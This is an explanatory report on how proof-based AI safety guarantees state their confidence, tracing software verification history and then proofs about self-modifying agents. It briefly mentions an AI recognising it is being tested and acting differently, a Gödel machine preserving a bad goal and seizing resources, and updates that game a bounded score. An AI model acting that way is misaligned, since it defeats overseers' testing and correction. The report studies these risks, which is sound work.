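# How ambitious AI safety guarantee agendas have stated and revised their confidence

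## What a safety guarantee claims and three ways to be confident in it

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Most of what they know about any particular system comes from testing, in which developers and outside experts put the system through many situations and record what it does. Some researchers want stronger evidence, a mathematical proof that the system will behave acceptably. They call the result a guarantee, which is a proved statement that a system has a stated property if listed assumptions hold.

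A guarantee agenda is a research programme that mainly promises to produce such guarantees for AI systems. These promises range from proving that an image classifier keeps its answer when a few pixels change to providing guarantees for systems that are more capable than people and act in the open world.

### A tank, a valve and a proof

A small example shows the parts of a guarantee. Bredereke (2003) and students in a Bremen course on safety-critical systems modelled a water tank. The level starts at 1 and rises by 1 per unit of time while the inlet valve is open. At level 10 the controller sends a command to close the valve, but the valve takes 2 units of time to respond, so the water keeps rising. Once the valve has closed, the level falls by 2 per unit of time. At level 5 the controller sends a command to open the valve, which again takes 2 units of time to respond.

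Suppose the tank overflows above 12. The specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, is "the level never exceeds 12". The world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, consists of the valve's delay and the rates at which the level rises and falls. The verifier is the procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed the same three parts for AI systems in general.

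The proof for the tank describes the level in each of the valve's four modes. When the valve is open, the level is between 1 and 10. While it is closing, the level is 10 plus the time since the command to close, so at most 12. When it is closed, the level is between 5 and 12. While it is opening, the level is 5 minus twice the time since the command to open, so at least 1. The starting state fits the description for an open valve, and if a state fits the description for its mode, it also fits the next mode's description when the mode changes. The level therefore always stays between 1 and 12.

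Those four descriptions form a proof certificate, which is a record of a proof that a small, simple program can check. Finding them might take a clever person or a large, unreliable piece of software, but checking them takes only a few lines of arithmetic, so nobody has to trust the person or software that found them.

A proof still relies on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for its conclusion to be true of the running system: the checker, the specification, the hardware and the assumptions. For the tank, this includes the level sensor and the valve. If rust slows the valve so that it takes 3 units of time to close, the theorem is still true but no longer describes the tank. The level peaks at 13 and the water overflows.

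### Three kinds of confidence

Someone who is confident in a guarantee may be confident that the theorem is correct, that its assumptions hold in the world, or that a research agenda will produce such a theorem in time and for the systems that matter. People often treat these as the same, but the evidence for each is quite different.

Confidence in the proof is the easiest to raise. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that both people and software make mistakes when producing proofs. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly, and small certificate checkers are one such technique. But figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false are scarce, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody was collecting them.

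The same two authors saw confidence in the assumptions as the deeper problem. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, but accidents happen to the real product, which may not match the description. A bridge engineer can allow for such a mismatch with a margin, by building for heavier loads than the bridge will ever carry. Software has no clear equivalent of load, so it is hard to say what its margin would be.

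Good engineers do get assumptions wrong by large factors. In a 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, helium escaped from the cooling system. According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), the flow was about ten times the "maximum credible" flow in the earlier risk analysis. That analysis was not a formal proof, but a proof that assumed the same figure would have failed in the same way.

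The specification can also be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, discuss an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 because their fuel tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers shared control of the fuel transfer, with the "healthiest" in charge. That computer calculated the right commands but could not send them to the pumps. The mistake was in the designers' idea of what counted as healthy. A proof that the software met its requirements would not have revealed this mistake. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, makes the general point to software engineers that a program can meet its specification and still be unfit for its purpose, because much of what people want from a system is unspoken and never written into the requirements.

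Confidence in delivery is a forecast about research, and a theorem about a toy system such as a tank is little evidence for it. Past success is also weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method that has worked in all n earlier projects, judged by someone who knows nothing else about it. The expected chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so three successes out of three give 80%. The formula assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, so it does not cover an agenda that has proved something about a toy system and promises the same for a general-purpose AI.

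Confidence can be high in one of these three ways and low in another. For the tank, the proof is beyond reasonable doubt, but the state of the valve is uncertain. For an ambitious AI agenda, a sceptic may accept that a machine-checked proof would be correct and doubt only that anyone will ever produce one whose assumptions are true. Writers on assurance have drawn part of this distinction. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) separates the logical soundness of a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to deploy from the degree of belief in its conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, likewise check the logic first and then attach probabilities, including one for each assumption. Neither paper covers delivery, since both start from an argument that already exists.

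### What a proved bound is worth

Suppose that a proof does exist, and that it limits the probability of harm to some small number. How much should a careful person then believe in that number? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked this about scientific risk estimates in general. Their answer is that an estimate gives only the probability of a catastrophe given that the argument behind it is sound. The probability that matters for a decision has a second term:

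P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

The vertical bar means "given that". A guarantee is "unsound" if its proof contains an error or one of its assumptions is false in the real world.

Take a proved bound of 1 in 10,000, a 2% chance that an assumption fails, and a 5% chance of harm if it does. (The numbers are invented, and the proof itself is taken to be free of error.) The first term is 0.0001 × 0.98, or 0.000098. The second is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001. The total is about 1.1 in 1,000, eleven times the proved bound. If the researchers now spend a year tightening the proof to 1 in a million, the first term all but vanishes and the total falls only to 1.0 in 1,000. The same effort spent on the assumptions would do far more:

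| Proved bound | Chance that an assumption fails | Chance of harm if it does | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 5% | 1.10 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% | 5% | 1.00 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 0.60 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 1% | 0.30 in 1,000 |

Under Bloomfield and Rushby's cautious rule, the doubt about a claim is at most the sum of the doubts about everything it depends on. Even twenty assumptions that are each 99.9% likely to hold can therefore leave a 2% chance that at least one fails. They no longer recommend the rule for assurance arguments in general, where several lines of evidence may support one another, but it remains a valid upper limit for a theorem that needs every one of its assumptions.

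Ord and colleagues write that an argument can fail because its theory, its model or its calculations are wrong. A checked certificate protects mainly against calculation errors. Their example of a model error is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy.

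Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States, an influential analysis put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. An error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far higher than the risk it estimated. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the reasoning ignored a selection effect: people can only observe a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, so the conclusion held, but nobody could have known that in advance.

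One objection is that extra uncertainty might lower the risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but when the claimed figure is close to zero, nearly any alternative is higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so some doubt always remains. They agree, but reply that a second, independent argument reduces it. The hardest problem, which they raise themselves, is that people have "very little idea" how likely disaster is once the safety argument has failed. The 5% in the example is therefore a guess, but the formula is still useful with rough guesses because it shows which term is largest.

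Specialists in certifying aircraft and reactors have arrived at the same calculation. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an assessor who is 99% sure that a new system fails at most once in a billion uses, and sure that it fails at most once in a thousand if that claim is wrong. The assessor can reasonably bound the chance of failure on the next use at about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times worse than the claim. They note that demonstrating an even lower failure rate with the same 99% confidence would not reduce this worst-case figure in early operation. Accident-free use does lower the bound, but slowly. An assessor who starts out 80% sure of a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 needs 1,000 uses without an accident to believe a rate of even 1 in 10,000. A fall-back argument, which is a separate case that the system would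 be tolerably safe even if the main claim were false, also helps. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, show that evidence for even a modest fall-back improves the early bound, as in the last row of the table.

### Why testing alone falls short

Testers can measure a system's failure rate without a proof if failures are only moderately rare. Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible down to about one failure in 10,000 demands. Civil aviation requires much lower failure rates. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* the testing time for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years to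 see one failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would wait 114 years.

A clean record also helps less than intuition suggests. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a program has run for some period without failing, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, it has an even chance of running for the same period again before its first failure. Such an observer would have to watch a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of a billion more. An observer who starts with strong beliefs may need to observe less, but then the confidence rests mostly on those beliefs, which need their own justification.

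Finding and fixing faults during testing has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130 failures.

These limits depend on the system. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a program that handles one input a day would need only about 16 months of testing if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. Computers have also become much faster, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that simulation had made very long tests practical. The doubt is then whether the simulator and the method for judging answers right or wrong can be trusted.

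Test results also depend on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million safe miles, after which human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. They also raise a concern specific to AI, that a system might recognise it is being tested and behave differently. Running the same test for longer would not reveal this.

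### The probability of perfection

Littlewood and Rushby instead approach very low failure rates by asking how likely a system is to be perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a critical failure however long it runs. This is weaker than full correctness, since a perfect system may still break some minor requirement. A program with a valid proof can still be imperfect if its specification is wrong, so they treat the proof as evidence that raises the probability of perfection, alongside clean tests and a simple design.

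The idea grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two separate systems for shutting down the reactor. The main system ran about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to call it faultless, but the backup was simple enough that it might be. Normally an engineer cannot multiply the failure rates of two such systems to get the chance that both fail, because a situation that defeats one is likely to be hard for the other. But whether the backup is perfect does not vary from one emergency to the next, so the chance that both fail is at most the main system's failure rate times the probability that the backup is imperfect.

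If the main system has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and the backup has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby then add 1 in 100,000 for mistakes common to both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what safety requires, for a total of 2 in 100,000. Better engineering of either system cannot reduce the total below the 1 in 100,000 added for shared mistakes.

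They suggest that credible values for the probability of imperfection run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 for very simple, heavily analysed devices, and note that nobody yet had experience in assessing it. A 2% doubt about a guarantee for a complex AI system seems low by that standard, since it is only twice the highest of those figures.

Clean tests can raise confidence that a system has no faults, but they add little when the possible faults would rarely cause a failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who is 70% sure, before testing, that a reactor protection system has no faults. If a faulty version would fail once in 1,000 demands, then by Bayes' rule 1,000 clean tests raise the assessor's confidence to about 86%, and 5,000 raise it above 99%. If a faulty version would fail only once in a million demands, 5,000 clean tests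 leave the assessor at about 70%, so nearly all the confidence has to come from the design and the proof.

### Which agendas, and why these

This report covers agendas that promised guarantees, or something close to them, as a main result and that have enough dated public writing to compare early claims with later ones. The starting list comes from Dalrymple and colleagues, who in 2024 named seven lines of work, from Christian Szegedy's in 2020 to Yoshua Bengio's in 2024, as central examples of one family. The report also includes older work on certified neural networks and on proofs about agents, because it made similar promises and has had longer to be tested. Proofs about ordinary software have the longest history and serve as a comparison.

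This sample favours programmes with prominent authors, funding and written plans, and it misses any that their authors dropped without saying so. The cases also overlap, so one person's change of mind can show up in several agendas. Bengio co-wrote the 2024 paper, and its lead author, David Dalrymple, worked at ARIA, the British research agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme. The share of these agendas that later lowered their claims is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that the next one will.

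## Proofs about ordinary software and protocols, 1969 to 2017

Alan Turing proved a small program correct in the late 1940s, and by the 1960s a few computer scientists hoped to make such proofs a routine part of programming. Their field, program verification, is the precedent that later AI guarantee agendas cite. Its supporters and critics published definite predictions, and enough time has passed to check many of them.

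### What Hoare hoped for in 1969

*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) gave programmers a way to build proofs line by line. In Hoare's notation, P {Q} R means that if the statement P is true before the program Q runs, then R is true when Q finishes.

The paper's worked example divides a whole number x by another, y, using repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. While r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For 17 divided by 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, and q ends at 3.

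The proof depends on the equation x = r + y × q staying true throughout. At the start it is x = x + y × 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds y to y × q, so the total does not change. The loop stops only when r is less than y, so q and r are then the correct quotient and remainder.

But if y is 0, the loop never stops. The theorem is still true, because it covers only what happens if the program finishes. Hoare pointed out that the rules gave no basis for proving that a program finishes.

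Hoare expected that once people had proved a program, its compiler (the software that translates it into machine instructions) and the hardware correct, they could predict the program's results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". He also expected proofs to help with documentation and with moving programs between machines. He gave no date or probability. He warned that proofs would not become widespread without much more powerful techniques, that they would be hard even for very good programmers, and that they might work only for quite simple designs.

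In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled that he had not expected industry to use program proofs widely until after he retired. He retired in 1999, and his forecast was correct.

### The attack of 1979

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the best-known attack on the field, computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification was "bound to fail".

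In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis described how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Its author explains it to colleagues, referees read it, and other people restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work. Publication alone does little to show that a proof is correct. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that a proof about a program would never get this kind of scrutiny from other people because it would be too long and dull for anyone to read.

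They also doubted that small proofs would add up to large ones. Real systems have long specifications that change all the time, whereas textbook algorithms have short ones that stay the same for decades. The payroll of the French national railway, for instance, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They concluded that it was basically impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough to do a real-world task, and noted that nobody had yet done so.

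Many readers were delighted, including Richard Hill of the market research company A.C. Nielsen. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), he wrote that users' real trouble was programs that met the wrong specification. He cited a survey of 69 organisations, which spent only 17% of their software maintenance and enhancement time on emergency fixes and routine debugging, and 60% on user enhancements, better documentation and efficiency.

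In the same set of letters, a verification researcher replied that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, because people trust the compiler, and that they could come to trust a proof checker in the same way. He estimated that a computer of the day could check all 1,907 pages of *Principia Mathematica*, a formal treatise on the foundations of mathematics, in less than two hours.

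He answered the objection about scale by saying that a program with a main part and n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs. Each proof relies on what the other subroutines are specified to do, not how they do it, so a change to one subroutine leaves most of the work intact. He conceded the objection about specifications, and said that most people in the field, himself included, had once held the view that the three critics attacked. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but "we have no way of proving what users want". He expected verified programs to have bugs such as sending out a cheque for $0.00, because nobody had specified that they shouldn't.

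The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also wrote in, comparing a program with no argument for its correctness to an unproved conjecture. In a later note on this *Letter to the Editor*, he complained that the three critics had attacked only the most naive version of verification, but conceded that that version had quite a few supporters.

The defenders turned out to be right about readers, since software now checks the proofs. But the specification problem remained. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) looked back on the paper with mixed feelings and still asked who proves that the specification is correct.

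### Fetzer's argument about models and machines

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer objected on different grounds, arguing that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not about a program, which makes a physical machine do things. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

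Fetzer's paper caused an uproar, although the more careful defenders of program verification conceded much of its argument. Barwise (1989) summarised their replies in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Bevier, Smith and Young wrote that they wanted highly accurate predictions, not mathematical certainty, and that a physical logic gate matches its mathematical description closely enough for this purpose. Dobson and Randell thought that Fetzer had misunderstood what proofs are for, but they also blamed the field for overselling itself. In their view, a proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible.

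In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks proof makes testing unnecessary. Some people did think so. In *The very idea of program verification*, a draft reply to Fetzer, McCarthy (1989) described the field's goal as eliminating the testing of programs on individual cases.

McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, also made an early inventory of a trusted base by listing what could still go wrong after a proof. The machine might break, its manual might describe it wrongly, the compiler or proof checker might have a bug, and the specification might not be what the customer wanted.

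His main example was a program that tells aircraft when to land. One specification covers only the program's inputs and outputs. It might require, for instance, that the program never clear an aircraft to land until the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. Another specification is that the aircraft land safely. Proving that requires assuming that the sensors are accurate, the radio works, the pilots obey, the aircraft function properly and no other aircraft are nearby.

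Barwise thought that Fetzer had found a real gap between model and world but exaggerated its importance, since all applied mathematics has the same gap. Engineers understand computers well, so their models of computers are better than most. Barwise was much less hopeful about modelling the computer's surroundings, because a proof that a whole system does its job needs a model of the people who use it, including their beliefs and desires. He called modelling the computer, or the solar system, "a piece of cake" by comparison. He added that many bugs in finished programs came from situations nobody had anticipated.

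### Hoare changes his mind

By the mid-1990s, software ran telephone exchanges and helped to fly aircraft, and hardly anyone had proved any of it correct. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, admitted that the problem of program correctness had "turned out to be far less serious than predicted". He cited the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had found several thousand deaths reliably attributable to dependence on computers. Only about ten of these were due to software errors, and most of those ten resulted from wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment.

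Hoare credited ordinary engineering with making software reliable: design reviews, planned testing, years of fixing bugs in products already in use, and programs that check their own data and restart after a fault. In one case, routine self-checks had lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. Many errors remained. He imagined a mature system in which each remaining error would appear about once in 5,000 years and users would find a hundred new ones every year. It would contain about half a million errors, and leaving them in place would usually be cheaper than fixing them.

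Research on proof had helped indirectly, by shaping programming languages and giving engineers better ways to reason about designs, but Hoare estimated that theory took about twenty years to reach practice. He wrote that science was full of broken promises, and that researchers now needed them "just to maintain a declining flow of funds". He thought researchers should not be blamed for failed predictions made to win funding, provided that their research had produced the understanding that people later needed. Funders may disagree, since they choose between agendas partly on the strength of such predictions.

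In the same paper, Hoare proposed a test for the field. He wrote that it would be a major milestone if specialists could find an obscure fault in the most critical part of a large system before it caused a failure.

In 2009 he criticized himself more harshly, saying he had been "spectacularly wrong" to expect testing to become less effective as programs grew, and that his basic mistake had been to set up proof in opposition to testing. He now thought tests work partly because they drive careless programmers out of the profession.

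Hoare had also failed to foresee that hackers would finally make industry interested in proofs. A bug that would trouble an ordinary user once in 5,000 years still matters if an attacker can trigger it on purpose. Hoare noted that hackers exploit weaknesses that no reasonable testing would find, and that only analysis of the program's text can detect them. The evidence behind his 1996 paper came mostly from accidents, so it has little bearing on systems that face a capable attacker.

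### A verified kernel and a verified compiler

The three critics had said in 1979 that verifying a real working system was impossible. Thirty years later, a team in Australia verified seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and which programs may communicate.

Klein and co-authors (2009) proved that the C code of the seL4 kernel always behaves as an abstract specification requires, which implies that the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation. In *seL4* (2010), Klein, Andronick and colleagues wrote that they had assumed that the compiler, the hardware, some assembly code and the boot code were correct. The title slide of a 2009 talk by Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues had "0 bugs" with an asterisk leading to "conditions apply".

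The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long. A computer checked the whole proof. Designing, documenting, building and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including a lot of new research and work on new tools.

The team later removed some of the assumptions. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved that the kernel's binary code, which the processor runs, correctly implements the C program, so they no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct. They also proved that the kernel enforces its rules on which programs may access what. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that the developers still test seL4. They test the parts that the proof assumes, versions of the kernel that it does not cover,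 the kernel's speed, and whether its interface is what they intended.

CompCert, a C compiler from the French research institute Inria, was tested more rigorously. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr described Csmith, which generates random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their output. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. They reported more than 325 new bugs to compiler developers.

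CompCert's developers had proved that its middle part, which turns a parsed program into assembly code, preserves the program's meaning. The testers found bugs in the middle part of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time. A reader of Lipton's 2019 post quoted this result in reply to him. The few bugs the testers found in CompCert were outside the proof. Some were in the unverified code that first reads the program. Another arose because the description of the target processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert relied on a separate program, the assembler, to catch numbers that exceeded it.

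This is strong evidence, because the testers tried hard to find errors and used the same method on unverified competitors. The developers also learned from the testing. By early 2011, the version in development was the only compiler tested for which Csmith could not find a program it mistranslated.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree with one another, even when messages get lost or machines crash. Such systems are notoriously hard to get right, but by 2015 researchers had built several with machine-checked proofs.

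In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None of the bugs was in the verified protocols that the computers used to reach agreement.

Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, which did not behave as the proofs assumed. Three more were in specifications. The other two were in the verification tools, and these are the most awkward for the field because a faulty tool can pass a program that it should reject. McCarthy had thought a bug was unlikely to make a verifier wrongly pass itself as correct, but these bugs undermined the guarantee for other programs.

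Fonseca and colleagues then built a tool to test the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The proofs had made testing more efficient by narrowing down where the remaining bugs could be.

### The helicopter that resisted its attackers

From 2012 to 2017, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to build vehicles that hackers could not take over. ARIA later cited HACMS as a precedent for its own AI programme.

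The vehicles included a small quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The engineers rebuilt only the most critical software with formal methods. On the helicopter, they used seL4 to isolate that software from unverified software, such as the code that ran a camera.

DARPA then gave a red team, a group of experts whose job was to break in, six weeks and the source code. On the helicopter, the engineers also gave the team full control of the part of the computer running the camera software. The team could not get from there to the flight controls or disrupt the flight. Before the rebuild, similar attackers had taken over the vehicles easily.

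One team's failure over six weeks is only a test result, and attackers with more money or time might have found a vulnerability. The proofs were also narrow. They covered who could interfere with the software, but did not show that the helicopter would fly safely in bad weather or choose sensible routes. Still, the engineers could protect the flight controls without verifying or even trusting the camera software. Some AI safety researchers hope to do something similar by putting a small verified component between a powerful AI system and the world.

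### A Wi-Fi proof that was true and not enough

Cryptographers have their own tradition of proof, known as provable security. They show that anyone who broke a scheme could use the same method to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard to solve in practice, such as factoring very large numbers. The proof is indirect because nobody can yet prove outright that a practical cipher is unbreakable. The guarantee assumes that the problem is as hard as experts believe and that the proof's description of an attacker covers what real attackers do. Paulson notes that researchers verifying a larger security design typically assume that the encryption is unbreakable.

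When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point. This handshake confirms that both sides know the network's secret and gives them a fresh key for encrypting their traffic. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved that the handshake keeps this key secret and that each side can be sure whom it is talking to.

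Twelve years later, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could still read some of the traffic. The attack could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset a counter that must never repeat under the same key, which weakened the encryption. The flaw was in the Wi-Fi standard itself, so it affected nearly every device, and manufacturers had to issue updates.

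The 2005 theorem still held, because the attacker never learned the key or impersonated either side. But the proof's model of the handshake left out the step in which a device puts the key into use, so the proof could not rule out a device doing this twice. The theorem therefore covered only part of what was required to keep users' traffic private. A careful reader in 2005 could have checked every line of the proof without noticing the omission.

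### How far proof reached, and at what cost

Apart from the two faulty tools, every failure in these cases came from something the proof assumed or left out. Paulson likewise concludes from seL4 and CompCert that people do not seem to find bugs in verified code. This supports high confidence that the conclusions of machine-checked proofs follow from their assumptions. It is weaker support for ambitious new guarantees, because experts chose systems they could verify or designed them to be verifiable from the start. Nobody knows how many other attempts people abandoned.

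Verified systems stayed small because the proofs took so much labor. The proof of seL4 needed about 27 lines for each line of C it covered, and the project produced about 300 verified lines per person-year. At that rate, verifying ten million lines would take more than 30,000 person-years. The telephone exchanges Hoare mentioned already ran tens of millions of lines in 1996. This estimate somewhat overstates the labor, since a second project could have reused seL4's tools and methods.

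Hoare estimated in 2009 that faster, cheaper computers and better algorithms had made automated proof a trillion times more powerful since 1969. But in a later commentary with the same title as Hoare's 1996 paper, Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, wrote that mainstream programmers had not adopted correctness proofs at all, and had instead adopted related methods that take less effort, such as tools that scan code for common mistakes.

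Since 2025, AI systems that write proofs have sharply reduced the effort of producing them. This makes it practical to verify more of the surrounding code, where most of the 16 bugs were. These systems help less with the step missing from the Wi-Fi model, or with Barwise's problem of describing the people who use a system, because somebody still has to decide what the proof should be about.

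## Proofs about how an agent will behave, 2003 to 2026

A proof about an AI agent's behavior has to cover decisions that nobody can list in advance, because the agent may learn, plan in situations its designers never imagined or rewrite its own code. A verified kernel, by contrast, only runs code that somebody has already proved correct. Researchers have attempted proofs about agents' behavior for self-modifying programs and for machines that are unsure what people want. For neural networks, one group has given up on proof and is looking for a weaker kind of argument.

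### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of the program interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. Another part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function (a formula that scores how well things go).

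The proof searcher writes candidate replacement programs and tries to prove, for each one, that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than continuing to search. Once it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The new program may replace every line of the old one, including the proof searcher. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine is in an environment that rewards pressing a lever, but it begins with a learning method that needs a very long set-up phase. A short proof shows that it should interrupt the set-up and start pressing the lever.

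His main theorem is that every such switch is the best one available. Continuing to search includes the chance of finding any better candidate later, so a proof that switching beats searching already covers those candidates. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and "best" means best according to the utility function and the axioms.

Schmidhuber gave no date or probability for a working machine. He accepted that the machine would have to ignore any improvement it could not prove useful, but thought that in such cases "humans cannot do much either". His conclusion left open the practical question of which theorems to supply at the start so that the machine would not have to prove them from scratch.

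The guarantee is that a change is useful by the machine's current utility function, not that the change is safe. The machine can change the utility function itself only if the change scores better under the current one, so it would preserve a badly chosen goal just as it would a good one. Schmidhuber also mentions a machine with a 100-year life that might spend ten years building faster hardware from the physical resources around it. Whether it would consider that people might want those resources for something else depends entirely on the utility function.

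The axioms about the environment are another weak point. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objected that proof-based agents must still assume how likely different environments are, so their conclusions about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates. Schmidhuber had partly conceded this when he wrote that real hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine would prove only that statements hold with some probability.

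### Replacing the proof with a test

Later self-improving programs were still called Gödel machines, but they no longer had to prove that a change would be beneficial before making it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) says that proving this for most changes is "impossible in practice". Even a change that seems sure to help, such as giving a coding agent a new testing tool, can work well in one set-up and confuse the agent in another.

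Their system let a coding agent edit its own code and then tested each new version on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model and the procedure that chose which versions to develop further stayed fixed. The researchers had to assume that an agent with better coding scores would also be better at improving itself.

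In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) kept a little more of the original idea. Their system accepts a change only with statistical evidence of improvement on a stated objective, and it limits the total risk of mistaken acceptances across all changes. They described the guarantees as weaker than those of formal proof.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) also proved that no automatic gate for accepting or rejecting changes can always reach a decision, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. If such a gate existed, someone could write a candidate program that runs the gate on its own code, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision would be wrong. A gate that makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time is impossible too.

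This means that a gate with no false approvals must sometimes reject improvements. It does not refute Schmidhuber, because a gate can avoid every bad change by rejecting everything, and the Gödel machine already rejects improvements that it cannot prove.

Moser and colleagues also showed how to get both properties back. If the gate scores a finite list of candidates on how they perform within a fixed running time, it can run them all. The guarantee then covers only this limited score. They constructed a series of updates, each of which raises the limited score and lowers the true one.

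### How Löb's theorem blocks trust in a successor

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, wanted to keep the proof. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff circulated a long draft about agents that build other agents. Their announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explained that an agent "tiles" if it will approve the construction of a very similar agent with similar goals, which approves another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The same idea applies to an agent that rewrites itself, because its future self is in effect a successor.

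Suppose that a parent agent and its successor both use the same system of axioms and rules, T, and that each takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. The parent tries to prove that the successor will be safe:

1. The parent knows the successor's design. It can therefore prove that if the successor takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe.
2. The parent still has to conclude that the action really is safe. For this it needs the rule "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe", for every action the successor might take.
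3. Löb's theorem, from 1955, says that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P.
4. So the parent can prove the rule for an action only if it can already prove that action safe. If it could prove the rule for all actions, T would prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones.

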